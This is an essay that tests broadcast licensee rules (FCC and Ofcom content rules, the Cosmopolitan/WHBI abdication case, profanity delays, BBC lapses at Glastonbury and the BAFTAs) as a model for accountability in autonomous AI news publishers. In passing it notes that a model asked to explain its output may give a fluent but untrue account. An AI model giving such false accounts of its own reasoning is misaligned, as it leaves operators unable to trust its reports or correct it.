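# Broadcast Licensee Responsibility as a Model for Autonomous AI Publishers

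## What a broadcast licensee answers for and what an AI publisher does

A broadcast licensee is the person or company licensed to run a radio or television station. The licensee answers to a regulator for everything the station airs, including unexpected remarks by live guests and programmes made by other companies. A growing number of websites and internet radio stations now run on AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a long series of steps without a person directing each one. The agent picks the subjects, writes the words and publishes them, often before anyone at the company has read them. Similarly, a radio station that takes live phone calls airs words that nobody there has checked. Broadcasters and their regulators have dealt with this problem for nearly a century, and their rules are worth trying on AI publishers.

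### The licensing bargain

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so in the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns frequencies and stations need a licence to use them. According to the FCC's manual *The Public and Broadcasting*, a licensee gets the use of the public airwaves and must in return operate in the "public interest, convenience and necessity". In practice, the station identifies its community's problems, airs programmes about them and lists those programmes every quarter in a public online file. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in a July 2026 television interview that broadcasters get free access to a resource worth billions of dollars and owe the public something for it (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

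The Communications Act of 1934 also gave station owners the editorial control they wanted, with the public-interest duty attached. Another camp had wanted stations to work as common carriers, like telephone companies, and sell airtime to anyone who asked. A station is responsible for everything it airs because it chooses all of it, whereas a telephone company is not blamed for calls it does not choose. The same Act forbids the FCC to censor. As the Supreme Court has read it, the agency may not inspect a programme before it airs but may consider past programmes when it judges the licensee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission’s (FCC’s) Authority Over Broadcasters’ Programming* (2025).

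The FCC makes that judgement mainly at renewal. A licence lasts up to eight years. Before renewing it, the FCC must find that the licensee served the public interest, committed no serious violations and showed no pattern of smaller ones that amounts to abuse. Members of the public can petition against renewal.

A regulator who dislikes a station's politics can misuse this power. In April 2026 the FCC ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal early, although their renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). ABC sued, calling the order retaliation for programmes the Trump administration disliked. On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review and wrote that the question was "not a close case". Her ruling is preliminary, and the FCC said it expects to win in the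 end (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).

### The content rules

Licensees choose what they broadcast, but the FCC enforces a short list of rules about content. Five of these rules are relevant to anyone who publishes quickly and without a script.

| Rule | What a station may not do | What the licensee must have known or meant |
|---|---|---|
| Indecency | Air patently offensive sexual or excretory material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. (obscene material is illegal at any hour) | Nothing in the rule |
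| Hoaxes | Air false information about a crime or catastrophe that directly causes substantial public harm | It knew the information was false, and the harm was foreseeable |
| News distortion | Falsify a news report about a significant event | It did so deliberately, and evidence from outside the broadcast shows it |
| Sponsorship identification | Air something in return for money or other value without telling the audience | Nothing in the rule |
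| Emergency tones | Transmit the public alert signals, or imitations of them, except in a real alert, an authorised test or an awareness announcement | Nothing in the rule |

The ban on emergency tones is the strictest. In a 2019 public notice the FCC restated it as applying "under any circumstances" outside the exceptions, for the plain reason that people who hear false alarms stop heeding real ones. (Fines are a separate matter: the Communications Act provides them for violations that are willful or repeated.)

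The right-hand column of this list would be hard to apply to an AI publisher. Suppose an agent invents a chemical fire in a real town, and the fire brigade responds. Under the hoax rule, the FCC would have to show that the licensee knew the report was false, but nobody at the company had read it. A complaint of news distortion would also fail. The FCC looks for evidence such as written instructions from management or signs of a bribe, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is not enough to allege that the licensee should have known. The FCC wrote both rules with dishonest broadcasters in mind, so the American rules on falsehood mostly would not cover a language model that makes things up without its operator's knowledge.

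In Britain, by contrast, the communications regulator Ofcom writes one Broadcasting Code for television and radio, which covers programme standards, sponsorship, fairness and privacy. Each Ofcom licence obliges its holder to observe the Code. Ofcom's *The legislative background* (2021) describes two levels of consequence. When a broadcaster breaks the Code, Ofcom normally publishes a finding that explains the breach. Statutory sanctions can follow if the breach was deliberate, serious, repeated or reckless. A station can therefore breach the Code unintentionally, though its state of mind bears on the penalty. That arrangement suits machine-written material much better, because Ofcom could issue a finding about the invented chemical fire without first asking what anyone at the station had known.

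Ofcom also defines the broadcaster broadly, as whoever has "general control" over what the service contains. That control extends to a link to an outside feature the broadcaster does not edit, because the broadcaster chose to include the link, and Ofcom can order it removed.

### Callers, guests and bought-in programmes

*The FCC and Freedom of Speech*, a consumer guide from the FCC, states the core rule of the American system, that licensees "are responsible for selecting all broadcast matter". They decide how to run their call-in shows and whether to edit them. The duty is the same whoever is speaking. If a caller swears at three in the afternoon, or a hired presenter takes money to praise a product, the station answers for the words as it would for a script written by its own staff, because it opened the line or hired the presenter. The same goes for a live guest or a programme bought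 from a supplier. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, one that stays with its holder even when the holder hires someone else to do the work, and courts have enforced it against licensees who left the running of a station to others.

The FCC licenses stations but not the networks themselves, so when a network programme causes offence, the agency acts through the stations that carried it. That is why a quarrel over ABC's network shows led to a review of eight local licences.

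The licensee's duty depends on its control over what it airs, as one exception shows. If a station lets one candidate for public office use its airtime, it must give rival candidates equal opportunities, and it may not censor the advertisements that candidates pay for. Because the station cannot control their content, the law protects it from liability if they are defamatory.

In another case, more than 500 American public radio stations carried a programme in 2023 that contained emergency tones when there was no emergency. The programme's distributor, American Public Media Group, settled with the FCC and agreed to pay $86,400, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *American Public Media Settles With FCC Over False EAS Tones* (2026). The ban on false tones covers anyone who causes their transmission as well as anyone who transmits them, so the FCC could act directly against the company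 whose single mistake had reached all those stations. I think the settlement leaves the stations' own duty unchanged.

A language model that hundreds of operators use puts its developer, the company that trained it, in something like the distributor's place.

### The autonomous AI publisher and its loop

An autonomous AI publisher is an AI agent that chooses, writes and publishes material to the public without a human approving each item. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can stop it; European Union law uses the word "deployer". Banafea (2026), who built one such system, World Pulse Now, describes its division of labour in *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence*. People set the goals, constraints and operating parameters, but they do not pick the headlines, summaries or rankings at the time of publication.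 Its models have limited freedom, since each does one defined job in a fixed sequence. Even a rigid pipeline counts as autonomous here if nobody reads each item before publication.

The work goes round in a loop. The agent begins by gathering material. World Pulse Now takes in other outlets' articles, while Citizen Portal, an American site, collects transcripts of council meetings and government documents. Then the agent chooses. World Pulse Now compares incoming articles by meaning, date and source, and once enough of them cluster together it creates a story; Banafea gives an example from January 2026 that drew on a dozen articles from seven news organisations over three days. Next the agent writes the item and releases it, and these two steps can be very quick. Ryan Merket, the founder of the American outlet RuntimeWire, gave his AI newsroom a transcript from a security conference, and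 about six minutes later the site had published a story, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, reported. (Merket did the gathering himself that time, so a person had at least chosen the subject.)

After releasing an item, the agent may read comments, listener requests and audience figures before it starts the next one. What it has stored from earlier rounds shapes each new item, so a stored mistake can recur in later ones. Reading reactions also lets strangers put words in front of the agent, much as a phone line lets callers put words on the air, except that a radio station usually has someone who talks to the caller first.

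K-BOT, an internet radio station that streams music around the clock with AI presenters, is a small and mostly harmless example of the whole arrangement. Listeners can send in a song title or a dedication, which the presenter may mention on air. According to K-BOT, one company supplies the voice, another the presenter's "brain" and a third the music. The Andon FM stations are also AI-run internet radio. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* profiles five text outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI to research, write and fact-check, with differing amounts of human review.

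Chatbots, AI-assisted newsrooms and social media platforms resemble an autonomous AI publisher but raise different problems. A chatbot answers one user who asked a question and can ask another, while an AI publisher addresses people who asked nothing and may not know that a machine wrote what they are reading. In a newsroom where AI drafts the copy and an editor approves it, somebody has read each item, and the ordinary law and habits of publishing apply. A social media platform ranks and removes posts that other people wrote. An AI publisher's operator cannot attribute the content to other people, because its own system wrote each item and decided to run it.

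In practice, the boundary between autonomous AI publishers and AI-assisted newsrooms is blurred. Daily News, a company that Ancestry.com cofounder Paul Allen launched in October 2026, lets anyone it accepts as an editor run a local paper full of AI-written articles. Of its 45 papers, 34 have a human editor, and 11 carry a label telling readers that the edition is automated and has no local editor yet, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. The 11 fit the definition, but the other 34 may not, since their editors can make as many or as few of the decisions as they like. One editor runs three papers, for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, in four to six hours a day. The business site Quartz is harder to classify. One reporter, apparently with heavy use of AI, produces most of it, at more than 50 stories a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one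 AI-assisted reporter*). Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story. A person's name is on the work, but approval at that pace may be little more than a click. A sensible test would be whether the person had time to read the item and a real chance to stop it.

### Outside the licence

Most of these publishers have no obligations to the FCC, which licenses stations that use the airwaves and states in its manual that it generally does not regulate information on the internet. *This Iconic California Radio Station Just Fired All Its DJs* (Catlin, 2026) reports that the Californian station KCAL 96.7 replaced its presenters with automation in August 2026. If KCAL put an AI presenter on its FM signal, the licensee would be responsible for everything the presenter said, whereas K-BOT can stream the same words to the same listener's phone without putting a broadcast licence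 at risk. Ofcom's Code likewise applies to the services Ofcom licenses and to the public broadcasters, so it does not cover an independent AI-written news site in Britain. General law, such as defamation, still applies to all of them.

Congress could not simply extend broadcasting's content rules to the web. The Supreme Court has allowed rules for broadcasting that might violate the First Amendment online or in print, chiefly because frequencies are scarce. Current law does not treat the operator of an AI publisher as a licensee, so the licensee model is a proposal about how operators should behave, and perhaps about what courts and legislators should expect of them.

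An operator who accepted the proposal would have the following work to do, roughly in the order in which it comes up:

1. Name the person or company that answers for everything the agent publishes, before the agent starts.
2. Decide which items to hold before release, and for how long. This gap is the delay.
3. Check the held items during the delay, which at these volumes means using software.
4. Watch the stream as a whole once it is running, and keep a means of stopping it that works.
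5. Keep a copy of exactly what the public received, with the time and the reasons behind it.
6. Settle who pays if an item harms someone.
7. Take complaints, correct what was wrong and accept a penalty where one is due.

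## Naming the party that answers for everything published

*Cosmopolitan Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978) shows how much of a station's operation a licensee can leave to others before it breaches its non-delegable duty. In that case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the FCC's refusal to renew the licence of WHBI, an FM station in Newark, New Jersey.

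### A station that sold its airtime

Cosmopolitan Broadcasting had run WHBI since 1962. Its controlling stockholder, Donald Lewis, turned to programmes for immigrant communities after a plan for a station aimed at Black listeners failed commercially. By 1969 WHBI was broadcasting 114 hours a week in about 18 foreign languages, roughly two-thirds of its schedule, and Cosmopolitan produced almost none of it. The company sold over 75% of its airtime to time brokers, who paid a flat fee for a slot and could fill it themselves, sell advertisements in it or resell parts of it. Religious groups bought most of the rest. One broker ran an early-morning English programme called *Kaleidoscope* by selling five-minute segments to anyone who would pay. The broker's advertisements promised on-air "training". Lewis had no contact with the buyers.

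Cosmopolitan applied to renew its licence in 1969. The FCC put off the decision, held a hearing and finally refused in 1976, on the ground that the company had abdicated its duty in three ways:

- It let brokers and other buyers of airtime choose the programmes.
- It had no effective way of knowing what the foreign-language programmes contained.
- Having lost control, it allowed many violations of FCC rules, including a lottery promotion, misleading advertising and poor record keeping.

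Cosmopolitan answered that it had control because it picked the brokers and agreed with them on each programme's language and general format. It added that the FCC had long allowed stations to delegate daily decisions. The court agreed that a licensee need not choose every record it plays. It also read the FCC as treating the sale of airtime as evidence of abdication, not as an offence in itself. But the FCC had never suggested that a licensee could do its duty merely by choosing a format and a language, and the court upheld the finding that Cosmopolitan had given up control.

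Neither Lewis nor any of his regular staff understood the foreign languages on the air, so he hired listeners who did, at a dollar a report, to monitor at least 15% of those programmes. They ticked boxes for the kinds of material they heard, such as news, music or politics. They also checked the advertisements against a list and certified that they had heard nothing obscene or defamatory. Lewis described the scheme to the FCC in 1967 and got no reply, which he later took as approval. The court found the scheme inadequate because Lewis could learn from a ticked box that a programme contained news, but not what the news had said. It did not say that 15% was too small a sample. The judges thought that closer contact between Lewis and his brokers might have made up for thin reports, but the reports were almost his only source of information about the programmes.

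Cosmopolitan called many of its violations inconsequential, but the court considered that irrelevant because the FCC had cited them as signs that nobody was in charge.

The company had also offered evidence that its programmes were valuable, including a list of about 75 prominent guests, but the FCC dismissed the claim without explaining why. The court sent that question back and told the FCC to consider whether refusing the licence would silence a unique outlet for its listeners. It took no view on whether that would be enough to save the station. Good programmes could reduce the penalty for abdication, but they could not show that Lewis had been in control.

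### The test, applied to a rented model

The FCC described the licensee's obligation as "an affirmative, non-delegable duty to choose independently all programming". Read with the rest of the decision, this lets a licensee hire other people for almost everything, as long as it knows what the station airs and can refuse it, because choosing a programme requires being able to turn it down.

Most operators of AI publishers pay a developer for access to a model, write instructions that set the subjects, tone and language, and connect the output to a website or an audio stream. Those instructions are roughly what Lewis agreed with his brokers, so by themselves they would fail the test. But the test does not require anyone to approve each item in advance, so an autonomous AI publisher could pass it.

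In 1967 the FCC asked licensees how they kept control of programmes in languages they did not speak. Some said that they dealt only with reputable people, saw translations of the advertisements beforehand and kept recordings of everything. The FCC replied that these precautions alone were not enough. An operator today might point to a well-known developer, a review of all sponsored copy and a complete set of logs. These are useful, but none of them requires anyone to find out what the agent published.

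Abdication by an AI publisher's operator would look much like abdication at WHBI.

| Failing | At WHBI | At an AI publisher | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one reads the output | Monitors ticked boxes and Lewis read the forms | The operator watches a dashboard of article counts and warning flags | People read a sample in full and note what the items claimed |
| No one can refuse it | Brokers had complete discretion over content | The agent publishes directly, and no one has both the authority and the means to hold an item | A named person can hold or remove any item without asking permission |
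| No one knows the language | No regular employee understood the foreign-language programmes | The agent publishes in languages that nobody at the company reads | A speaker of each language reads a sample |
| The work passes to strangers | Brokers resold time to people Lewis never met | The agent hands tasks to other agents that the operator did not choose | The operator approves each outside agent or blocks them all |

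WHBI had to find a broker for each new language, whereas a model can write in dozens at little extra cost. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, who mentioned minority-language bulletins among the services that newsrooms automate or expect to automate. The researchers also had language models rewrite 12 news articles for five kinds of audience. The new versions kept each article's main idea but only about 75% of the facts the researchers had marked as essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that figure by about five percentage points. An editor who has read only the original therefore cannot assume that the other versions carry the same information.

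Unlike Lewis, the operator can have a second model translate each bulletin back into the operator's language within seconds. If someone then reads the translation, that probably serves the purpose of the FCC's policy better than a dollar report did. Two models can make the same mistake, however, so a person who speaks the language should still read some of the originals.

### Current law

Several recent laws also rule out the machine as the responsible party, though none goes quite as far as the broadcasting rule.

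Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found one defendant who had tried that argument and none who had won with it. That defendant, Air Canada, told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had given a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

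Business groups opposed AB 316 because they feared that it would keep out all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The law as it stands lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An operator in California can therefore still argue that it took reasonable care, or that the developer was to blame. A licensee facing its regulator has a harder time, because it answers for the broadcast whoever was at fault. (Damages claims follow their own rules.)

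In the European Union, Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

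The European Commission (2026) sets strict conditions for dropping the label. Human review means that people with relevant knowledge examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone has and uses the authority to "approve, alter or reject" the text. Written editorial policies, automated review and quick approvals do not count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The party with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find its name and contact details easily.

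These conditions are close to the test in *Cosmopolitan*, but they are optional. A website that posts unread AI articles about EU policy can comply with Article 50(4) by labelling them, without anyone holding editorial responsibility. WHBI could not have kept its licence by disclosing that nobody at the station knew what it was broadcasting. The label is useful because it shows readers that a machine wrote the text, but it does not give them anyone who answers for it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, goes further. Its signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication and a holder of editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

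The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which governs television and video on demand, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 extends that definition to the press and applies it whether or not national law makes the company liable for the content. The definition is difficult to apply when an agent selects the stories. If the operator monitors the agent's choices and can overrule them, the operator has effective control. If nobody does this, it is hard to say that anyone has editorial responsibility, and the site may not count as a media service. The lack of control that put Lewis in breach of his duty could therefore place a publisher outside the EU's rules for media companies.

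Publishing without human review or editorial control would also put an AI publisher outside Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which entitles media companies to a warning and a chance to reply before a very large online platform removes their material for breaking its terms. To qualify, a company must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without such review or control. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* describes the declaration. ENPA, the European newspaper publishers' association, had argued that purely AI media without human oversight should get no protection, and that newspapers should not lose theirs over automated weather updates or stock tickers. An operator that depends on social media for its readers has reason to seek this status, while other operators can ignore Article 18.

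China assigns responsibility most directly. Article 9 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, makes companies that offer these services to the public legally responsible as producers of online content. In effect, the law treats the company as the author of what its model writes. The company's responsibilities include keeping out political material that the state forbids, so other countries would want to adopt only the rule about who is responsible.

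### Knowledge and control along the supply chain

The main objection to making a single party responsible is that the operator can neither know nor control much of what it would answer for. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, drawing on British and European rules on online platforms, personal data and finance. They argue that regulators hold a firm responsible on the assumption that its staff can foresee the risks of what it does, control them, and explain afterwards what went wrong. An AI agent undermines all three assumptions because the firm sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, sometimes with the help of other AI systems it finds itself.

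The knowledge the operator lacks is spread along a chain of suppliers. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but does not know that someone will use it to report on a particular town council. A company that adapts the model for newsrooms knows something about news but less about the model. The operator knows the town but may never have heard of the failures the developer has seen. Suppliers often keep such information confidential, and sometimes do not realise they have created a risk.

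Other risks appear only when the parts work together. For example, a search tool might return old articles to a model that treats whatever it reads as current. Each part does what its maker intended, but the site reports a three-year-old fire as tonight's news. Reed and colleagues conclude that rules aimed only at the operator leave it liable for risks that it cannot understand or control, while the companies that helped create those risks are not held responsible. They add that people's legal responsibility for their agents or machines is not normally absolute, but depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

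Reed and colleagues also describe a perverse incentive for firms to do little monitoring of their AI systems, because they can then plead ignorance instead of producing evidence of their own failures.

*Cosmopolitan* is a good answer to the last point. Lewis did not know what his station was broadcasting, and the FCC counted his ignorance against him. A firm has an incentive to look away when a rule punishes only the violations it knew about, and a duty to know removes that incentive.

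The rest of the objection is partly right, since no operator can foresee a particular false sentence. But a station cannot foresee what a caller will say either, and it still answers for a call that it chose to take and could have cut off. The operator likewise chose to publish text that nobody had read, knowing that some of it would be wrong, and it can stop at any time.

Data protection authorities have reasoned similarly. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

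Reed and colleagues would also keep the operator as the "primary responsible actor", since it governs the service in which the AI acts, and would add duties for developers and other suppliers. The licensee model allows such added duties, as the FCC's settlement with the distributor of the false emergency tones showed.

### A named editor without control

An operator could also technically comply with the rule by printing an employee's name at the foot of the page. If that employee has no time to read the articles and no power to stop the agent, the public has someone to blame, but nothing else changes. Yu and colleagues connect this danger to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In a badly designed organisation, the worker nearest to the machine takes the blame, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

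Their interviews suggest that the danger is real, although many answers concerned hypothetical cases. Six of the 16 interviewees said that a human author or editor should answer for AI-related errors. One described a colleague who lost her position over an AI-generated image in a news report and had been "very busy and stressed out" at the time. A journalist in China said that their pay and resources limited how much they could check. A German manager said that management was responsible, since no broadcaster could employ 15,000 people to check its machines, but excused management when staff had been negligent or had skipped the approval procedure. That exception is a problem because staff tend to skip procedures when they have too little time to follow them.

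*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, recognised standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. An organisation can easily make a junior editor responsible while keeping the right to decide, or leaving that right with the software.

Broadcasting reduces this problem by putting the duty on the licensee. When WHBI's monitoring failed, the FCC pursued the company that had designed the forms and set the pay, not the listeners who had filled them in for a dollar each. An AI publisher should likewise name its legal owner as the party that answers to the public. The Commission's guidelines allow this, since a company can hold editorial responsibility.

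The owner should then appoint someone for each shift with the authority to hold items and stop the agent, and give that person enough time to read. If there is too much for the available people to read, the owner can publish less. An employee whose name is on the page usually cannot make that decision, which is a good reason to make the owner responsible.

### Passing costs to suppliers

Skall (2026), in *Special Report*, a column for broadcasters, advises every station that uses AI to adopt an AI policy and to obtain certifications from programme suppliers and advertisers about their own use of AI. If a supplier certifies that a programme contains no cloned voices and this turns out to be false, the station has grounds to recover some of its losses from the supplier, but it remains responsible for having broadcast the programme.

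Operators can use contracts in the same way. The law firm Stephenson Harwood recommends that companies review their agreements with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the duty to label AI text falls on whoever makes the decisions. An operator that buys finished articles from an AI news supplier could ask for a certification much like a station's.

The operator will find a developer harder to bargain with. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about what an agent will do because its behaviour is so unpredictable, and a one-person radio stream has no leverage over a company with a billion users. A developer also could not honestly certify that its model will never report a fire that didn't happen. It could promise to disclose known failures, keep a given version available for a stated period and give notice before changing it. Those promises would help the operator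 more than a general assurance of quality.

Regulators can give customers more bargaining power with suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource their computing to ensure that suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers, according to Reed and colleagues. Publishers have no such rule to rely on, and a small operator will mostly have to accept the developer's standard terms.

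### Suppliers who cannot explain themselves

The comparison with broadcasting is weakest on how the responsible party learns about a presenter's plans and reasons. Lewis could have telephoned his brokers, or asked the Hungarian presenter what he planned to say about an election and used the answer to decide whether to keep him on. A station manager who hears something alarming can ask the presenter why he said it. Presenters sometimes lie when asked, but they remember their reasons and could lose their jobs.

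An operator can put the same question to a model and will get a fluent reply, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation need not be true. The operator also can't learn much by inspecting the model directly, since even its developer can explain only part of how it arrives at a sentence. The operator therefore has to rely on what the model writes, which makes reading the output more important for an AI publisher than it was for WHBI. Tests before launch can help, and an operator can test more thoroughly than a station could, because it can give a model a thousand practice assignments while a station can't rehearse its callers.

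Updates make those tests outdated. If a broker had replaced his presenter, listeners would have heard a new voice, but a developer can change a rented model while keeping its name and much of its style. An agent that used to handle crime reports carefully may suddenly become careless with them. Reed and colleagues quote a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority which found that changes to shared systems can affect many firms at once without any single firm seeing the pattern. An operator that runs an openly released model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Everyone else should treat an update like a new presenter. The named party should give the old and new versions the same assignments and have someone read both sets of results before deciding whether the new version may publish.

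## Deciding what to delay and for how long

Whoever is responsible for an item can refuse it only if they have time to examine it before the public receives it. Radio stations that take phone calls get this time from a broadcast delay. The host and caller talk normally, while the station stores the studio sound and transmits it a few seconds later.

### How the equipment works

Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017) describes a machine that stores studio sound in computer memory and sends it to the transmitter after a delay, which is eight seconds in the manual's example. If a caller says something that the station must not air, an operator presses a button marked DUMP. On the factory settings, the machine then deletes the latest four seconds of sound and joins what is left, so listeners hear no bleep.

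Only four seconds of delay remain, and the machine has to rebuild the rest while the programme continues. It takes about two minutes to go from no delay to eight seconds. *Broadcast delay line* (Factor, 1981), a patent for an early digital version, explained how to do this without lowering anyone's voice. The machine moves its playback point back by about eight thousandths of a second at a time, fading out the old position as it fades in the new one. If it does this during a pause in speech, nobody can hear the join. Restoring six seconds takes about 750 of these jumps, and the speaker seems to talk a little more slowly. The station can block callers automatically until the delay is long enough again.

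The button removes a fixed length of sound, which can be too little. If an operator needs six seconds to realise that a caller's sentence is libellous, one press removes the last four seconds, but the first two still go out unless the operator presses again. Eventide notes that a safe delay depends on the operator and on how complex the offending speech is. An operator can recognise a swear word in a moment, but may need to hear a whole sentence, and know something about the person it concerns, to recognise a slander.

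Stations built the first delays from tape recorders. WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, apparently started the practice in 1952 for a call-in show. FCC rules then barred stations from airing live telephone calls but allowed recordings, and a call on a six-second tape delay counted as a recording. The phrase "seven-second delay" comes from the spacing of the two tape machines a station needed, according to RIKLBLOG's *The Rest of the Broadcasts* (2021). An operator who cut a remark had to cover the gap with a bleep or a jingle until clean tape came through.

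Eventide's *Flashback #9.2* recounts how the company replaced the tape with memory chips in 1977. Each circuit board held 0.8 seconds of sound, so a 6.4-second delay took eight boards. The newer unit described in Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Delay* holds up to 80 seconds. If each press cuts eight seconds, the operator can press ten times before the delay runs out.

Stations bought delay machines to avoid fines and lawsuits. A review in Radio World suggested that slander by callers had become a bigger problem than swearing. The machine it reviewed cost $1,995 and was meant for stations that could not afford a better one. Many small stations had risked going without one and relied on the host to shut callers down quickly.

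Networks also delay whole programmes for scheduling reasons. In 1948 ABC and NBC used tape to cope with daylight saving time, according to Radio World's *A brief history of delayed programming*. A delay of an hour or more leaves time for editing.

A delay of any length works only if someone notices the problem, knows what the rules require, and acts before the time runs out. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, failed at different steps in two recent cases.

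### Glastonbury, June 2025

Senior BBC staff met on 10 June 2025 to decide how to cover that month's Glastonbury music festival, according to Complete Music Update's *BBC Glasto team had authority to cut Bob Vylan stream says chief* (2025). According to BBC News' *Kneecap Glastonbury gig 'higher risk' than Bob Vylan, BBC says*, the BBC put seven acts in Category A, the highest risk it would accept for a live stream, and rated the Irish rap group Kneecap above that level. It therefore recorded Kneecap's set, checked it and put it online afterwards. It decided that on-screen warnings, without a delay, would be enough for the Category A acts.

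One of the seven was Bob Vylan, a punk duo. During their set on 28 June, the singer led the crowd in chanting "death, death to the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces). BBC staff monitoring the stream escalated several problems. The editorial team put up warnings twice but decided not to cut the feed. The BBC later admitted that this was an error, as quoted in *BBC will no longer broadcast "high risk" performances following Glastonbury fallout* (Townsend, 2025).

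The staff had noticed the problem. Some of the 550 BBC staff at the festival had the authority to end the stream, according to BBC News' *BBC staff at Glastonbury had power to cut Vylan feed*. But the staff misjudged which rule applied. Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, told MPs that very experienced people "read it as harm and offence", put up warnings and left the stream running, according to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Davie himself thought the performance was plainly antisemitic.

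The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, its internal complaints body, later partly upheld four complaints (BBC News, *BBC partly upholds complaints over Bob Vylan set*). It found that the duo's comments, taken together, could fairly be called antisemitic and that the broadcast broke the BBC's guidelines on harm and offence. The staff had therefore applied the right section of the guidelines but chosen the wrong response. The unit did not find that the broadcast was likely to incite crime, because the chant was directed at an institution rather than at individuals or an ethnic or religious group. It also found no breach of impartiality, since coverage of a music festival need not meet the standards for news. Ofcom (2026) considered one complaint about that day's Glastonbury stream and took it no further.

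An eight-second delay might have changed very little. Staff who thought a warning was enough would probably still have broadcast the chant, though with a better-timed warning. They could have consulted the BBC's editorial advisers in Salford or its lawyers, but as Complete Music Update pointed out, the chanting would presumably have ended before they got an answer. A half-hour delay would have left time to consult them.

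Davie heard about the chant at about 5 p.m. and ordered staff to keep the set off the on-demand service. Advanced Television's *BBC makes changes to live-streaming music events* (2025) reports that the live feed, which had moved on to other acts, stayed up until shortly after 8 p.m. while staff looked for a technical solution. The BBC knew what it wanted to do but had no quick way to do it. A BBC source told LBC that taking the feed down was not as straightforward as hitting a button.

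Under its new policy, the BBC will not broadcast or stream high-risk musical performances live. Davie described this to MPs as putting such acts on a delay. The BBC also promised to provide on-site editorial advice at major festivals and to give staff more detailed guidance on when to withdraw a stream. These two changes deal most directly with what went wrong, because they help staff make that decision.

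### The BAFTA awards, February 2026

The BBC showed the British Academy Film Awards on 22 February 2026 after a two-hour delay and still aired a racial slur. John Davidson, a campaigner whose life inspired the film *I Swear*, was in the audience. He has Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary outbursts that can include offensive words. To prepare for this, the organisers had planned to brief the audience, give the host lines to read, and bleep or edit out the strongest language, according to Screen Daily (2026).

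Davidson shouted the slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award. Nobody in the BBC's editing truck noticed. About ten minutes later he shouted it again as Wunmi Mosaku accepted her award, and this time the editors recognised the word and cut it immediately.

The Executive Complaints Unit treated the removal of one slur as evidence that leaving in the other was an honest mistake, since the editors had no reason to cut only one deliberately. STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026) reported that the unit also found the slur left in the broadcast "extremely indistinct" on the recording. But TheWrap's *BAFTA's N-Word Debacle Was a Perfect Storm of Bad Hearing, Bad Decisions* (2026) reported that it was clear enough in the hall that organisers asked the host to address it on stage.

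The editors in the truck had a second chance to notice the slur when BAFTA and others told them that someone had shouted one, but they assumed this meant the slur they had already removed. Warner Bros, the studio behind Jordan and Lindo's film *Sinners*, had immediately asked BAFTA to have the slur edited out, according to The Nightly's *Warner Bros immediately asked BAFTAs to edit out racial slur*. If the warning had included an exact time, the editors might have gone back to the right moment. An independent review for BAFTA (2026) found that people had not escalated early warning signs and that the event lacked a clear command structure.

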